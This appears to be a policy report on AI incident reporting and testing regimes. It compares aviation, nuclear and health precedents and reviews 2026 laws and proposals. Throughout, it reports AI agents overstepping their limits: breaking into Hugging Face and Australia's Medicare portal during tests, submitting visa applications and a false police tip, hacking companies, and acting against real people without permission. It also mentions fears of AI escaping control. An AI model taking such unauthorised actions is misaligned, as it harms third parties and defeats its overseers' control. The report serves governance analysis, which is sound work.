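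COVID-19 tested this system. On 31 December 2019, WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on the city health commission's website and an online disease-alert service. It asked China for verification the next day and received an answer on 3 January, later than the regulations allow. Also on 3 January, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the disease. Chinese laboratories had the virus's genetic sequence days before it became public on 11 January.

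It is harder to show that China broke the 24-hour notification rule, because the 24 hours start only when the government has assessed the event. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting AI incidents may have the same weakness.

WHO was slow too. It declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, but an independent panel that WHO's members had requested later concluded that the outbreak probably met the criteria by 22 January.

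Prompt reporting can also hurt the country that reports. In November 2021, scientists in South Africa identified the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, and the government promptly reported it. Within days, many countries had banned flights from southern Africa, although the variant was already spreading elsewhere. Under the International Health Regulations, governments are supposed to avoid unnecessary restrictions, but WHO cannot enforce this. Governments therefore have a reason to wait until another country reports first.

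Amendments to the International Health Regulations that took effect in September 2025 add a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee to help countries comply. They add no penalties, and the United States rejected them.

### Which conditions recur?

| Condition | Aviation | Nuclear power | Public health |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visible, countable event | Crashes, yes; near misses, only if someone reports them | Large releases, which neighbours can detect | Often not until the disease has spread |
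| Few operators | A few big aircraft makers, but many airlines | Somewhat over 400 power reactors | No; an outbreak can start anywhere |
| A shared interest in others' safety | Strong; airlines share airspace and passengers' trust | Strong; one accident can close plants abroad | Strong, but the first country to report bears most of the cost |
| A technical body with staff | ICAO and national investigators | The IAEA and national regulators | WHO and national health agencies |
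| Learning kept apart from blame | Mostly | In the operators' own inspections | Hardly |

No regime meets all five conditions, and public health shows that a technical body and a shared interest are not enough. The most important condition seems to be that others can find out about an event even if it isn't reported, because a government or company that expects exposure has much less to gain from silence.

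### Does AI meet them?

**Visibility** is AI's weakest point. Nobody noticed Anthropic's earliest test breaches for about three months. AI incident rates are also hard to calculate, because researchers have no agreed denominator like the number of flights in aviation. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), which introduced the AI Incident Database, points out that aviation accidents share a well-defined setting, whereas people can use AI anywhere. Rates are still possible for narrow activities. If every developer published its rate of breaches in hacking tests, as Anthropic in effect did, outsiders could see whether containment was improving.

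Public health has a better way to handle poor visibility. An AI body with WHO's powers could have taken the outside researchers' account of the RubyGems incident, asked the US government to check it with OpenAI, and expected a first answer within a day.

The **number of operators** is more favorable for AI, at least at the frontier, where a handful of companies train the most capable closed models. These companies are like aircraft makers, and the businesses that deploy their models are like airlines, but far more numerous and spread across every industry. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that AI incident databases cover many industries and lack aviation's infrastructure for investigations. A developer could join every inquiry into its model, as an aircraft maker's engineers do, but each industry would need investigators who understood its systems.

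AI developers have a **shared interest**, but a weaker one than nuclear operators have. Anthropic checked its old tests after reading about OpenAI's breach, and a disaster at one company would probably bring stricter rules for all. But a developer can also gain from a rival's trouble. Airlines compete too, but an airline that grounds a faulty aircraft for a week does not expect its competitors to build a decisively better one in that time.

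The **technical bodies** for AI are small. AI institutes have skilled testers, but no international organisation has investigators who travel to the scene of an AI incident. METR's inquiry at OpenAI relied on three people. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as nascent, whereas epidemiologists and aviation researchers already forecast which kinds of incident will recur. It also argues that collecting reports does not by itself reduce risk. The Washington collision in aviation, the industry with the most experience of reporting, supports this.

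The EU's AI Office receives incident reports and can also fine the companies that send them, the same arrangement that failed in the United States in 1975. Companies will still report some serious incidents because the law requires it, but few are likely to volunteer near misses to a body that may punish them. California has separated the two roles somewhat, since its emergency office receives the reports and its attorney general seeks the fines. *Beyond Training* (2026) takes up a proposal by the aviation law scholar Chatzipanagiotis to separate reporting under the AI Act from liability and create independent investigators. It warns that unless operators, regulators and investigators are separate institutions, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

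### The case against the analogy

Aviation and health are useful precedents for reporting AI incidents but not for deciding which AI models are dangerous, because a model's capabilities can stay hidden. Engineers know roughly how fast and how far an airliner can fly before it carries passengers. A developer may not know that its model can break into a defended network, and if it finds out, it may have commercial reasons to keep quiet. No foreign monitoring station can detect such a capability the way Swedish workers detected fallout from Chernobyl. Incidents are harder to hide because they leave traces on other people's computers.

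AI's military value is a more serious objection. Governments made the older regimes easier to accept by leaving weapons out. The Chicago Convention covers only civil aircraft, and the nuclear convention does not require reports of weapons accidents. Governments cannot draw the same line between civil and military AI, because a frontier model that repairs a bank's software can also attack an enemy's network.

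Arms control faced this problem more directly, and *Beyond Training* notes that researchers on technical verification draw on it. IAEA inspectors measure uranium and plutonium to check that countries do not divert them to weapons, but an AI model's abilities involve no comparable material to measure. The five states that the non-proliferation treaty recognises as nuclear powers also do not have to accept full inspections. These include the United States and China, the two countries whose AI matters most.

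The speed of change in AI is a problem for anyone who copies Annex 13's timetable. An aircraft type may fly for 30 years, so a report that takes a year can still protect passengers for decades. In AI, a test result can be out of date within about a month, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview. But many of the lessons from 2026 apply across models. For example, accidentally leaving a model with internet access during a hacking test would be as dangerous with next year's models. A preliminary report within 30 days, followed by a longer inquiry, would suit such lessons well.

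The comparison with aviation fails most clearly for open-weight models. Regulators can ground an aircraft type or revoke an airline's licence, but they cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and people who run it at home hold no licence to revoke. Health authorities face a similar problem with viruses, which have no operator, and they cope by collecting reports from the people affected.

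*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* describes CVE, a public list used in computer security that gives each software flaw a single identifier that every industry can use. A similar identifier for dangerous behaviour in an open-weight model would let a waterworks in Peru and a bank in Japan recognise that they had the same problem, even if the original developer never reported it.

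Researchers disagree about how much AI governance can borrow from other industries. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that those who write about domestic AI safety are quite optimistic about adapting proven rules from nuclear power and other industries. *Beyond Training* cites Vermeer's more cautious view that the governance of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering offers partial lessons but no complete template. Vermeer's view fits the evidence better. Annex 13 offers a good procedure for investigating a known incident across borders, and the health regulations offer one for following up a rumour, but neither provides a way to find out what an unreleased model can do.

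## Which events lead governments to adopt reporting and testing rules?

In 2026, frightening AI events led governments to issue new demands, guidance and plans within weeks or months, but none of these binds companies yet. The binding measures, such as the EU's requests for information and the US export controls on two Anthropic models, used powers that governments already had.

### Two theories of how events change policy

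The political scientist Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) studies focusing events, which are sudden and fairly rare. A focusing event harms a particular place or group, or reveals that greater harm to one is possible, and the public and officials learn of it at about the same time. People who have long wanted a change can then point to the event, and their opponents find it harder to prevent public discussion of the issue.

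A standard example is the Exxon Valdez, an oil tanker that ran aground off Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress had argued over a general oil spill law for more than a decade and passed one in August 1990. Other disasters change much less. Birkland found that earthquakes did more than hurricanes to get prevention onto Congress's agenda, although hurricanes strike the United States more often. Seismologists and engineers were organised and had proposals for safer buildings. Hurricane prevention had few such advocates, and Congress mostly discussed relief.

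John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which draws on nearly 250 interviews with people in and around the US government, explains why ready proposals matter. A "policy window" opens, usually briefly, when officials see a problem, somebody has a workable proposal, and the politics favour action. Kingdon found that a disaster rarely opens a window by itself. It matters more when it confirms an existing worry or when similar events follow.

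In 1937, a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in the United States. Its maker had not tested whether it was poisonous. A bill to strengthen drug law had been stuck in Congress since 1933. The deaths led Congress to pass it in June 1938, with a new requirement that companies show a drug is safe before they sell it.

Both theories are easier to apply in hindsight. An alarming event precedes almost every law, so a researcher who starts from the law will usually find one. For the events of 2026, it helps to check what governments had already planned and whether their responses address what happened.

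### The events and responses of 2026

| Event | Response | Already planned or in place | What the event seems to have changed | Binding on companies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, April | US executive order, 2 June | Voluntary tests by CAISI | A role for the security agencies and a classified test of hacking ability | No |
| AI agents' break-ins, disclosed from July | White House accord, 29 September; disclosure demand and federal guidance, October | Voluntary government review of models before release | Promises of controls and outside auditors; pressure to disclose | No |
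| The same break-ins, seen from Brussels | Warning to developers, September; requests for information by October | Enforcement powers from 2 August | Which companies the AI Office examined first | Yes, under the AI Act |
| Medicare breach, which OpenAI reported on 10 September | Australia's plan for a regulator and mandatory reporting, 10 November | National AI standards, and AI laws from 2027 | Much of what the law is to cover | Not yet |
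| CNN's report about a Chinese ship, 18 September | US proposal of an alert system, 20 September; US-China channel, late September | Trade talks and Xi Jinping's visit | Unclear | No; it concerns governments |

The June order followed a demonstration of AI's abilities rather than an accident. Defense One links the administration's change of approach to Mythos, which had started discussions in Washington about how quickly AI can find weaknesses in computer networks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber added to the concern. The order's classified benchmark supports this explanation because it measures only hacking. The order also directed the Treasury to set up a voluntary clearinghouse for the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. But Mythos did not determine the order's strength, because the administration weakened an early draft after companies complained.

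The September accord also resembles the events before it, since the companies promised to keep their models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. It is harder to say which event mattered most, because the Medicare news and the accusation over RubyGems both came in September. A researcher also resigned publicly from Anthropic over fears that AI could escape human control, and *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the furore that followed. Kingdon's point that similar events reinforce one another applies here.

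Trump had already unveiled the Super Intelligence Force when Anthropic disclosed in October that its models had submitted visa applications and a false police tip. According to Hoefer's chronology, the disclosures prompted the Force to demand that companies report such incidents immediately. They probably had less influence on the federal guidance, which came out the day after the Force's first formal meeting, because three agencies are unlikely to have written ten detailed practices in so short a time. The disclosures may have affected the timing of the guidance but not much of its text.

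Legislatures can act without an accident if they have a proposal and enough votes, as Europe and California did when they adopted their main rules. In 2024, the AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the start of the AI Office's enforcement powers, and it was a coincidence that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face three weeks before that date. California's SB 53 did not follow an AI disaster either. The governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, asked a group of experts for advice, and signed SB 53 in September 2025.

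### Australia's response to the Medicare breach

OpenAI's agent got into Australia's Medicare portal in June, but the government did not find out until September. In July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese launched an Office of AI to coordinate national standards. This timing allows something close to an experiment, because it shows what the government planned before it knew of the incident. SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (2026) lists energy, copyright, productivity, education and labour rights among the subjects of the standards. The standards were to add to existing work on online safety and on the risks AI posed to children and national security.

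On 10 November, two months after OpenAI's email, Albanese said AI companies would have to report breaches and a new regulator would oversee their security controls, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). The regulator could impose "significant penalties". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the existing AI Safety Institute would independently assess models, and companies that refused could face penalties.

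Australia would probably have legislated on AI even if an OpenAI bot had not breached a health system. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that the government was already discussing tighter regulation and preparing AI laws to start in 2027. But SBS's account of the July plan mentions neither incident reporting nor a regulator, so the breach seems to have strongly influenced what those laws would cover.

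This was a large response to what Albanese called minor direct effects. The choice of victim helps to explain it, because Australians prize Medicare, which keeps confidential health data on most of the population (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*). Australians were also already worried about AI, with 64% saying in a June poll by the Lowy Institute, a think tank, that its risks outweighed its benefits.

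Kingdon's other two conditions were also in place. Australian firms already had to disclose intrusions within 72 hours, according to The Straits Times, so lawmakers had a model to copy. The government was used to arguing with American technology companies, having banned under-16s from holding accounts on popular social media. The companies most affected, OpenAI and Anthropic, told parliament in October that they would welcome laws requiring them to report data breaches by their agents, Reuters reports.

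The prime minister's department (PM&C) led the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which calls the breach a "valuable, galvanising opportunity" and finds that it mattered less for its immediate effects than for what it revealed about Australia's preparedness. That is close to Birkland's definition of a focusing event.

The review's recommendations are more cautious than the prime minister's announcement. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) sets out the main ones:

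- **Recommendation 3** is to "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines, for misaligned behaviour and hacking by agents among other things.
- **Recommendation 4** is to explore ways to support prompt reports of incidents and near misses. One example is a protection modelled on Australia's "Limited Use" rules, which restrict what the government can do with information that companies share about cyberattacks.
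- **Recommendation 8** is to look at options for criminal law. One is a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model engages in harmful conduct, if the company did not take reasonable steps to stop it.

The government accepted all 18 recommendations, but it was advised only to consider a duty, so its acceptance did not create one. It plans to introduce the bill in 2027. Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the June breach would have broken the proposed laws. The government had not given details of the penalties, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

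PM&C also recommends encouraging frontier AI companies to set up research and training in Australia, to give the government more leverage over them. This could work, since a regulator can more easily fine a company with local offices and staff. But it could also reduce that leverage, because a minister who wants a company to build a data centre may be reluctant to punish it.

### Did a mistaken intelligence report lead to the US-China channel?

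On 18 September, CNN reported that US forces had come close to boarding a Chinese ship during the war with Iran earlier in the year. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an intelligence analyst queried an AI chatbot using information related to the ship's manifest, and the chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to turn the answer into a standard report, so it looked like ordinary intelligence. Aircraft were already in the air when officials rechecked the evidence and called off the operation. CNN relied on four unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

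Two days later, US officials proposed to China an alert system for AI incidents, and within about a week the two governments announced their channel. A Chinese column, Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), infers from this timing that the near-boarding led to the channel, though it acknowledges that neither government had linked the two.

The dates alone are weak evidence. Senior US and Chinese trade officials were already talking by 16 September (Rao, 2026, *Top US and China trade officials hold talks*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had picked up where they "left off in Beijing" (Mueller, 2026, *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*). *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026) describes the proposal as part of the preparations for Xi's visit. Governments seldom take an idea like this from a news story into negotiations in two days.

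US officials knew about the ship long before CNN did, so the episode could have influenced them earlier, but no public evidence shows that it did. The episode also doesn't fit the channel's expected purpose well. According to Huxiu, American accounts gave examples such as sabotage by a runaway AI, weapons of mass destruction, leaks of technology and attacks on critical infrastructure. A chatbot's mistake about a ship's cargo is not clearly any of these, although it might have had worse consequences than most of them.

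CNN's report may still have made the proposal easier to defend in Washington. Without a document or a participant's account that connects the two events, the timing could just as well be a coincidence.

### Events that led to no new rule

Google disclosed that Gemini had hacked three companies, but no government is known to have adopted a rule in response. In late November, Fischer and Presta still found no US federal law that clearly required companies to report such cases, and no break-in had clearly met the definitions in the state laws. In Britain, models under test at UK AISI acted against real people and organisations without permission. UK AISI tightened its security, but Britain still doesn't require incident reports or tests before release.

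Birkland's definition may help explain the British case. The harm was spread across unconnected people and projects, and a government agency had been running the tests, so no single injured group could demand action from a company. This is only a guess, and the government may have had other priorities.

OpenAI's internal alerts in June could not have led to a rule at the time, because nobody outside the company knew about them. If a narrow reporting law does not require companies to report near misses, legislators see few of them and have less reason to think that the law is too narrow.

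### What kind of event could come next?

Deaths are the most likely cause of new laws. The drug law of 1938 is one precedent, and California's law on AI companion chatbots is another. California passed it in October 2025, after several teenagers who had confided in chatbots killed themselves and their parents campaigned for protection. From July 2027, operators of these chatbots must report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The law also suggests that reporting rules adopted after deaths may cover only the product involved.

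An infrastructure failure would affect many voters at once, but people would notice it long before they knew its cause. In the waterworks example, residents would learn within hours that their taps were dry, but they might not hear about the AI agent for weeks, after public attention had moved on. Serious failures and deaths would also be more likely to meet the thresholds in existing laws, so governments might start by enforcing those laws.

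**Harm that crosses a border** has led to treaties, as Chernobyl did within months. The Medicare breach also crossed a border, but Australia responded mostly with plans for its own law. According to Pearlman, it also used the breach to support its decision to join the appeal led by Norway and Finland. An incident that hit several countries at once would probably do more for international reporting, because no government could deal with it alone.

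A company that hid a serious incident would give legislators an obvious reason to demand reports. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise dragged a pedestrian about six metres in San Francisco. Cruise's first report to the federal regulator left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month, and Cruise later paid a $500,000 criminal fine over a false report. The authorities could act quickly because Cruise needed a permit and already had to report crashes. Australia had no such rules when its Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet criticised the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure. The government then promised to make reporting mandatory.

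The evidence that a **first EU fine** would spread such rules is weaker. Other governments have copied EU digital law without waiting for fines. Brazil passed a data protection law similar to the EU's in August 2018, several months before the first large fine under the EU law. A fine might even discourage other governments from copying the rules. When the Commission fined the social network X €120 million in December 2025, senior US officials reacted angrily, and a smaller country might not want a similar dispute with the US.

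A court judgment could make testing standard without a new statute. In the 1932 US case *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried them then, but the court held the owners liable anyway. A court could similarly decide that a careful developer would have outsiders test its model. A judgment in a company's favour might also lead to legislation, if it exposed a gap that voters found unacceptable. Australia's interest in a "failure to prevent" offence comes partly from doubt about whether existing criminal law covers what an AI agent does.

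Insurers have created testing regimes before. In the 1890s, American fire insurers funded the electrical testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, now a large testing and certification company. Hoefer expects insurers to learn from incident reports which controls reduce risk. But in 2025, several insurers asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI from their policies. Such exclusions could push businesses that deploy AI to ask for outside tests, but they would put less pressure on developers rich enough to cover their own losses.

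A **change of legislature or government** can open a policy window without an accident, and Kingdon treats it as one of the main ways this happens. It can also close one, as when Trump returned to office and scrapped the Biden administration's review of powerful models. A new Congress takes its seats in January 2027, but any bill it passes will need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

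### The risk of regulating the last accident

The Titanic sank in 1912 with too few lifeboats, and in 1915 Congress passed a law requiring ships to carry more. That summer, the owners of the Eastland, a Chicago excursion ship that was already unstable, added lifeboats and rafts. On 24 July it rolled over beside its dock, and 844 people died. The extra weight made the ship more top-heavy, though it was only one of the causes.

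Legislators can also pass measures that address the wrong cause. When TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York in July 1996, many people suspected a bomb, and Congress approved new airport security measures within three months. Investigators concluded in 2000 that vapour in a fuel tank had exploded, probably because of a short circuit.

The Hugging Face breach could have led to the same mistake. A law drafted in July, before METR found that test answers were not the agents' main target, might have concentrated on hiding those answers. The October guidance in the United States is limited in a different way, because it mostly covers highly capable agents during training and testing. It would do little about an analyst who trusts a chatbot's account of a ship's cargo.

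Waiting for a full investigation is also a poor answer, because political support may be gone by the time it ends. Legislators can reduce the problem by quickly passing duties that do not depend on what caused the incident, such as reporting it, keeping the logs and letting investigators in. They can leave technical requirements to a regulator that can change them. Australia's plan has some of this flexibility, since Bot Mutiny lists responding to updated standards among the duties under consideration. A fixed date for reviewing the law would also help, because by then investigators would know more about the accident that prompted it.

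## Which proposals for stronger regimes are on the table, and what opposes them?

The most detailed proposals are American. A bill before Congress would make developers of frontier models report incidents and undergo outside audits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to go further by letting the government block dangerous models. The UN secretary-general wants a global framework within a year, but no text exists yet. President Trump opposes global rules and can veto any bill that Congress passes.

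### The main bill in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, drafted the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a long bill that covers subjects from school lessons to fraud. Its first part deals with frontier models. In July, they and others introduced a stand-alone version of that part, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The duties it sets vary with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

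The July bill may differ from the June draft in its details. In the draft, a critical safety incident is any of three things:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft
- a failure of the measures meant to reduce a model's risks
- loss of control of the model

None of these categories requires a death or an injury, whereas most of the state laws' categories do. The Hugging Face breach would very probably have counted as a loss of control. In May, OpenAI discovered that an agent had internet access it was not supposed to have, which might have counted as a failure of risk measures.

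However, the draft's list of definitions doesn't cover "loss of control" or "failure". A risk measure arguably fails every time a user tricks a chatbot into answering a question it should refuse. If developers reported all such cases, CAISI would have trouble finding the important ones.

A developer would have 15 days from discovery to report to CAISI, or 24 hours to tell the police if lives were in danger. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, so if the breach counted as an incident, a report would have been due by 27 August. Waiting until 10 September, when OpenAI emailed the Australian government, would have risked a penalty of up to $14 million.

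The FRONTIER Act would also require audits by "independent verification organisations". Under the June draft, CAISI would license these auditors, set rules on their qualifications and conflicts of interest, and read their reports. It could refer a bad result to the US attorney general. An auditor would check whether the developer obeys the law and whether its safety framework, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. The definition of an audit does not mention testing a model's capabilities, though safeguards would be hard to judge without some tests.

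A weak point of Obernolte and Trahan's proposal is that it calls safeguards adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor would have to compare, for example, a hoped-for cancer drug with a small chance of a deadly epidemic. Nobody can estimate either with much confidence, and a developer could justify almost any risk by predicting enormous benefits.

The draft would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, more than the $84 million that the think tank IFP recommends. But the section that establishes CAISI expires three years after the law takes effect. If Congress did not renew that section, no one would license the auditors.

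In exchange for these duties, developers would no longer have to follow the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, which the FRONTIER Act would override, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). The effect on incident reporting would be mixed, because the federal definition in the June draft is much broader, but New York and Illinois would lose their 72-hour deadlines.

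### The bill that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. The bill also requires outside evaluators, but Hashim points out that the evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

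Under the bill, the Commerce Department could stop a dangerous model only by persuading a federal court. The court would decide every question afresh, without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the bill does not tell the court to consider the harm of not stopping the model. The bill would also bar state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thinks it would probably make dangerous models harder to block than they are now.

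The case for involving a court is reasonable. After June's export controls on two Anthropic models, companies have reason to want a judge who can protect them from an arbitrary decision. But a court that has to settle technical questions from scratch may be slow, and the bill does not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or model safety. With the state laws gone, only Congress could tighten the rules. Hashim does consider the bill's provisions on company security, containment failures and the automation of AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's.

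Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft bill put the company's published ideas into legislative language because policymakers had wanted to see them in that form. He added that the draft left out some of what Anthropic would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Anthropic promised to revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

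### Amodei's November plan

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a much stricter law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes its five parts:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or start using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outsiders they license, test every frontier model. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
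3. Outside evaluators work within each company, with "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices.
4. A "speed limit" prevents AI from improving itself without people. One option is a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to build later ones.
5. The law moderates how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The plan covers internal use, so it would have let the government demand a risk assessment before OpenAI started using the unreleased model that took part in the Hugging Face breach.

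Evaluators based at OpenAI might also have questioned the June decision to let the hacking test continue. For that to help, they would need the right to go to a regulator without the company's permission. The plan's outline leaves such details for later.

Evaluators could also become too familiar with the companies they assess. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York stationed examiners inside large banks. In 2009, David Beim, a finance professor the New York Fed had asked to review its performance, found that its staff had been too deferential to those banks. The US nuclear regulator posts inspectors at every nuclear power plant and limits this risk by moving them to a different plant after some years. AI evaluators could also rotate between companies if there were enough of them.

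On several points, Amodei's plan contradicts the bill that had leaked six weeks earlier:

| | FRONTIER Act and its June draft | Bill that Anthropic circulated | Amodei's November plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates? | Auditors whom CAISI licenses | Evaluators who certify themselves | Agencies or outsiders they license, and evaluators inside companies |
| How could the government intervene? | The attorney general can sue for fines and orders to comply with the transparency rules | The Commerce Department asks a court to block a model | The government blocks a model through a defined administrative process |
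| State laws on frontier AI | Federal law replaces them | Federal law replaces them, and states cannot suspend a model over catastrophic risk | States can go further in most areas |
| Form | Bill introduced in July 2026 | Draft under revision | Outline |

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz had attacked the October draft but strongly agrees with both points. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan has met "a chilly reception" elsewhere.

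### Prospects after the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. Bills that have not passed expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so supporters of the FRONTIER Act will have to reintroduce it unless it becomes law by then.

A spokesperson for the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, said AI would be a top priority for the new majority. Stanton interviewed two academics, who disagree about what will follow and gave no probabilities. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the Trump administration to veto anything Congress passes, and thinks a bipartisan majority large enough to override a veto is possible but unlikely. An override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of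 doing nothing and may cooperate.

Cohen's prediction may be too firm. The accord that Trump signed with six companies in September says it might make sense for its steps to become law over time. Trump would find it harder to reject a bill that made those promises legally binding than one that let the government block models, because he has already praised the promises.

### The UN's call for a global framework

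UN Secretary-General António Guterres closed the summit in Barbados on 23 November by asking governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He also asked for credible, independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and for openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

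A year is very short for a negotiation that has not begun. Governments adopted the nuclear notification convention within five months of Chernobyl, but they all knew what kind of accident it had to cover. Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so he will not be there to press for a result.

In 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies that could help, both limited to non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together to discuss it. In July, the Panel's preliminary report warned that safeguards were failing to keep pace with AI's capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)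 reports that Guterres told the Security Council that countries should use the two bodies to agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. Neither body can make a company submit a model for testing or report an incident.

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed one of the most practical designs for a stronger regime in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would set standards and check whether each country's regulator enforced them, but it would not inspect companies itself. If a country failed the check, others would refuse to import its goods made with AI and could refuse to sell it AI chips. As with ICAO's audit of Thailand, the pressure to comply would come from other countries' restrictions, so the design would work only if the largest markets joined.

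The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival, published a much more restrictive draft treaty in 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. Inspectors would track AI chips, so enforcement would not depend on measuring how dangerous a model is, which avoids the weakness of negative test results. But the treaty would also stop most frontier development, which neither government has shown any wish to do.

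### Trump's objection to global rules

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). There are serious reasons for this position. A global regulator would give power over American technology to governments that do not build it and would lose little if it were delayed. Correcting bad rules would require many countries to agree. Because AI could speed up medical research, a bad rule could also cause deaths.

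The argument applies to a world regulator with power over companies, but much less to an exchange of incident reports or a design like Trager's, in which each country regulates its own developers. The United States has accepted international standards and audits in aviation for decades without giving up control of its airlines.

Trump's position also leaves some room for stronger regimes. He said AI had harmful elements that needed careful management, and China's foreign ministry said he called for cooperation on it. His government had agreed to a channel with China for AI incidents two months earlier.

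### Regulatory capture and small developers

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that a leading company asks for costly rules because it can afford them and its smaller rivals cannot. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) lists this among the accusations Anthropic had already faced for supporting regulation.

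Some supporters of regulation have a related worry. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Anthropic is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and objects to letting the industry police itself.

The October draft is the best evidence for their suspicion, but it shows a company seeking weak rules rather than burdensome ones. The November plan would impose inspectors, delays and possible bans on Anthropic as well as its competitors. Congress can guard against capture by judging each provision on its merits and by giving a public body the power to license auditors, as the draft FRONTIER Act does.

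The burden on small developers depends on the law's thresholds. The draft's incident and transparency duties apply only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $50 million in the previous year. Only those with revenue above $500 million must publish a full safety framework. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a limited audit would cost a company with $50 million in revenue 0.6% to 1.2% of that revenue. That cost would be noticeable but is unlikely to ruin the company.

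But revenue is a poor measure of danger. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. Under the draft, such a company would have no duty to report, however capable its models became. A threshold based on spending as well as revenue would cover it without affecting a small firm that adapts another company's model.

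### Antitrust and trade secrets

US antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict trade, so a company's lawyers may worry when its engineers want to describe a failure to a rival. The risk is low if the engineers share only technical facts. In 2014, the two federal antitrust agencies said that properly designed exchanges about cyber threats were unlikely to cause problems, and a 2015 law explicitly exempted such exchanges.

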